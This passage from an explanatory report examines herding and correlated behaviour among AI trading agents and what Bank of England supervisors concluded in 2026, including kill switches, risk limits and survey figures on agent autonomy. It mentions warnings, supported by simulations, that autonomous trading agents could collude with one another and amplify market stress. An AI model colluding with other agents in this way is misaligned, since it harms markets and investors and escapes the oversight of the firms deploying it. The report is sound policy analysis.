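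Agents don't have to differ in everything. If an operator knows that the check should always be run, it can require every agent to run it and vary only things that need not match, such as when each agent acts. In Kohli's most effective remedies, every client kept a risk limit and only the settings differed. Differences between agents don't always hinder coordination either. In the fund experiment, private estimates led copies of DeepSeek to reason more alike. Diversity is most useful when nobody knows in advance which common choice will be dangerous.

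### What supervisors have concluded

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, has assessed these risks twice in 2026. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that endangered the system. Firms rarely used advanced AI for core lending, insurance or trading decisions, partly because they found it too hard to interpret and predict.

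The committee expected the risks to grow, possibly fast. It also worried that firms deciding whether to deploy AI agents might ignore the harm to others, such as making markets more prone to sharp movements. It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The finding concerns how widely firms use AI and the rest is a judgement about the future, so neither measures how similarly AI agents behave.

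In April, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament that the Bank's tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports. The Bank is also considering emergency limits on trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

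Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, warned in a May 2024 speech that deep-learning traders could make markets brittle and highly correlated (summarised in FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Simulations with learning programs support the concern about collusion, but Hall was warning about what could happen, not reporting observations of deployed agents.

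Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee discussed agents again later that month, including how they respond to similar information and interact across firms. The committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each system worked as intended, though it judged their use in systemically important functions to be limited. It called for safeguards to keep pace with the authority that firms give agents.

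A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, gives some measure of that authority. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover only the firms that answered. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which places AI portfolio managers in simulated markets to study how such agents might behave together.
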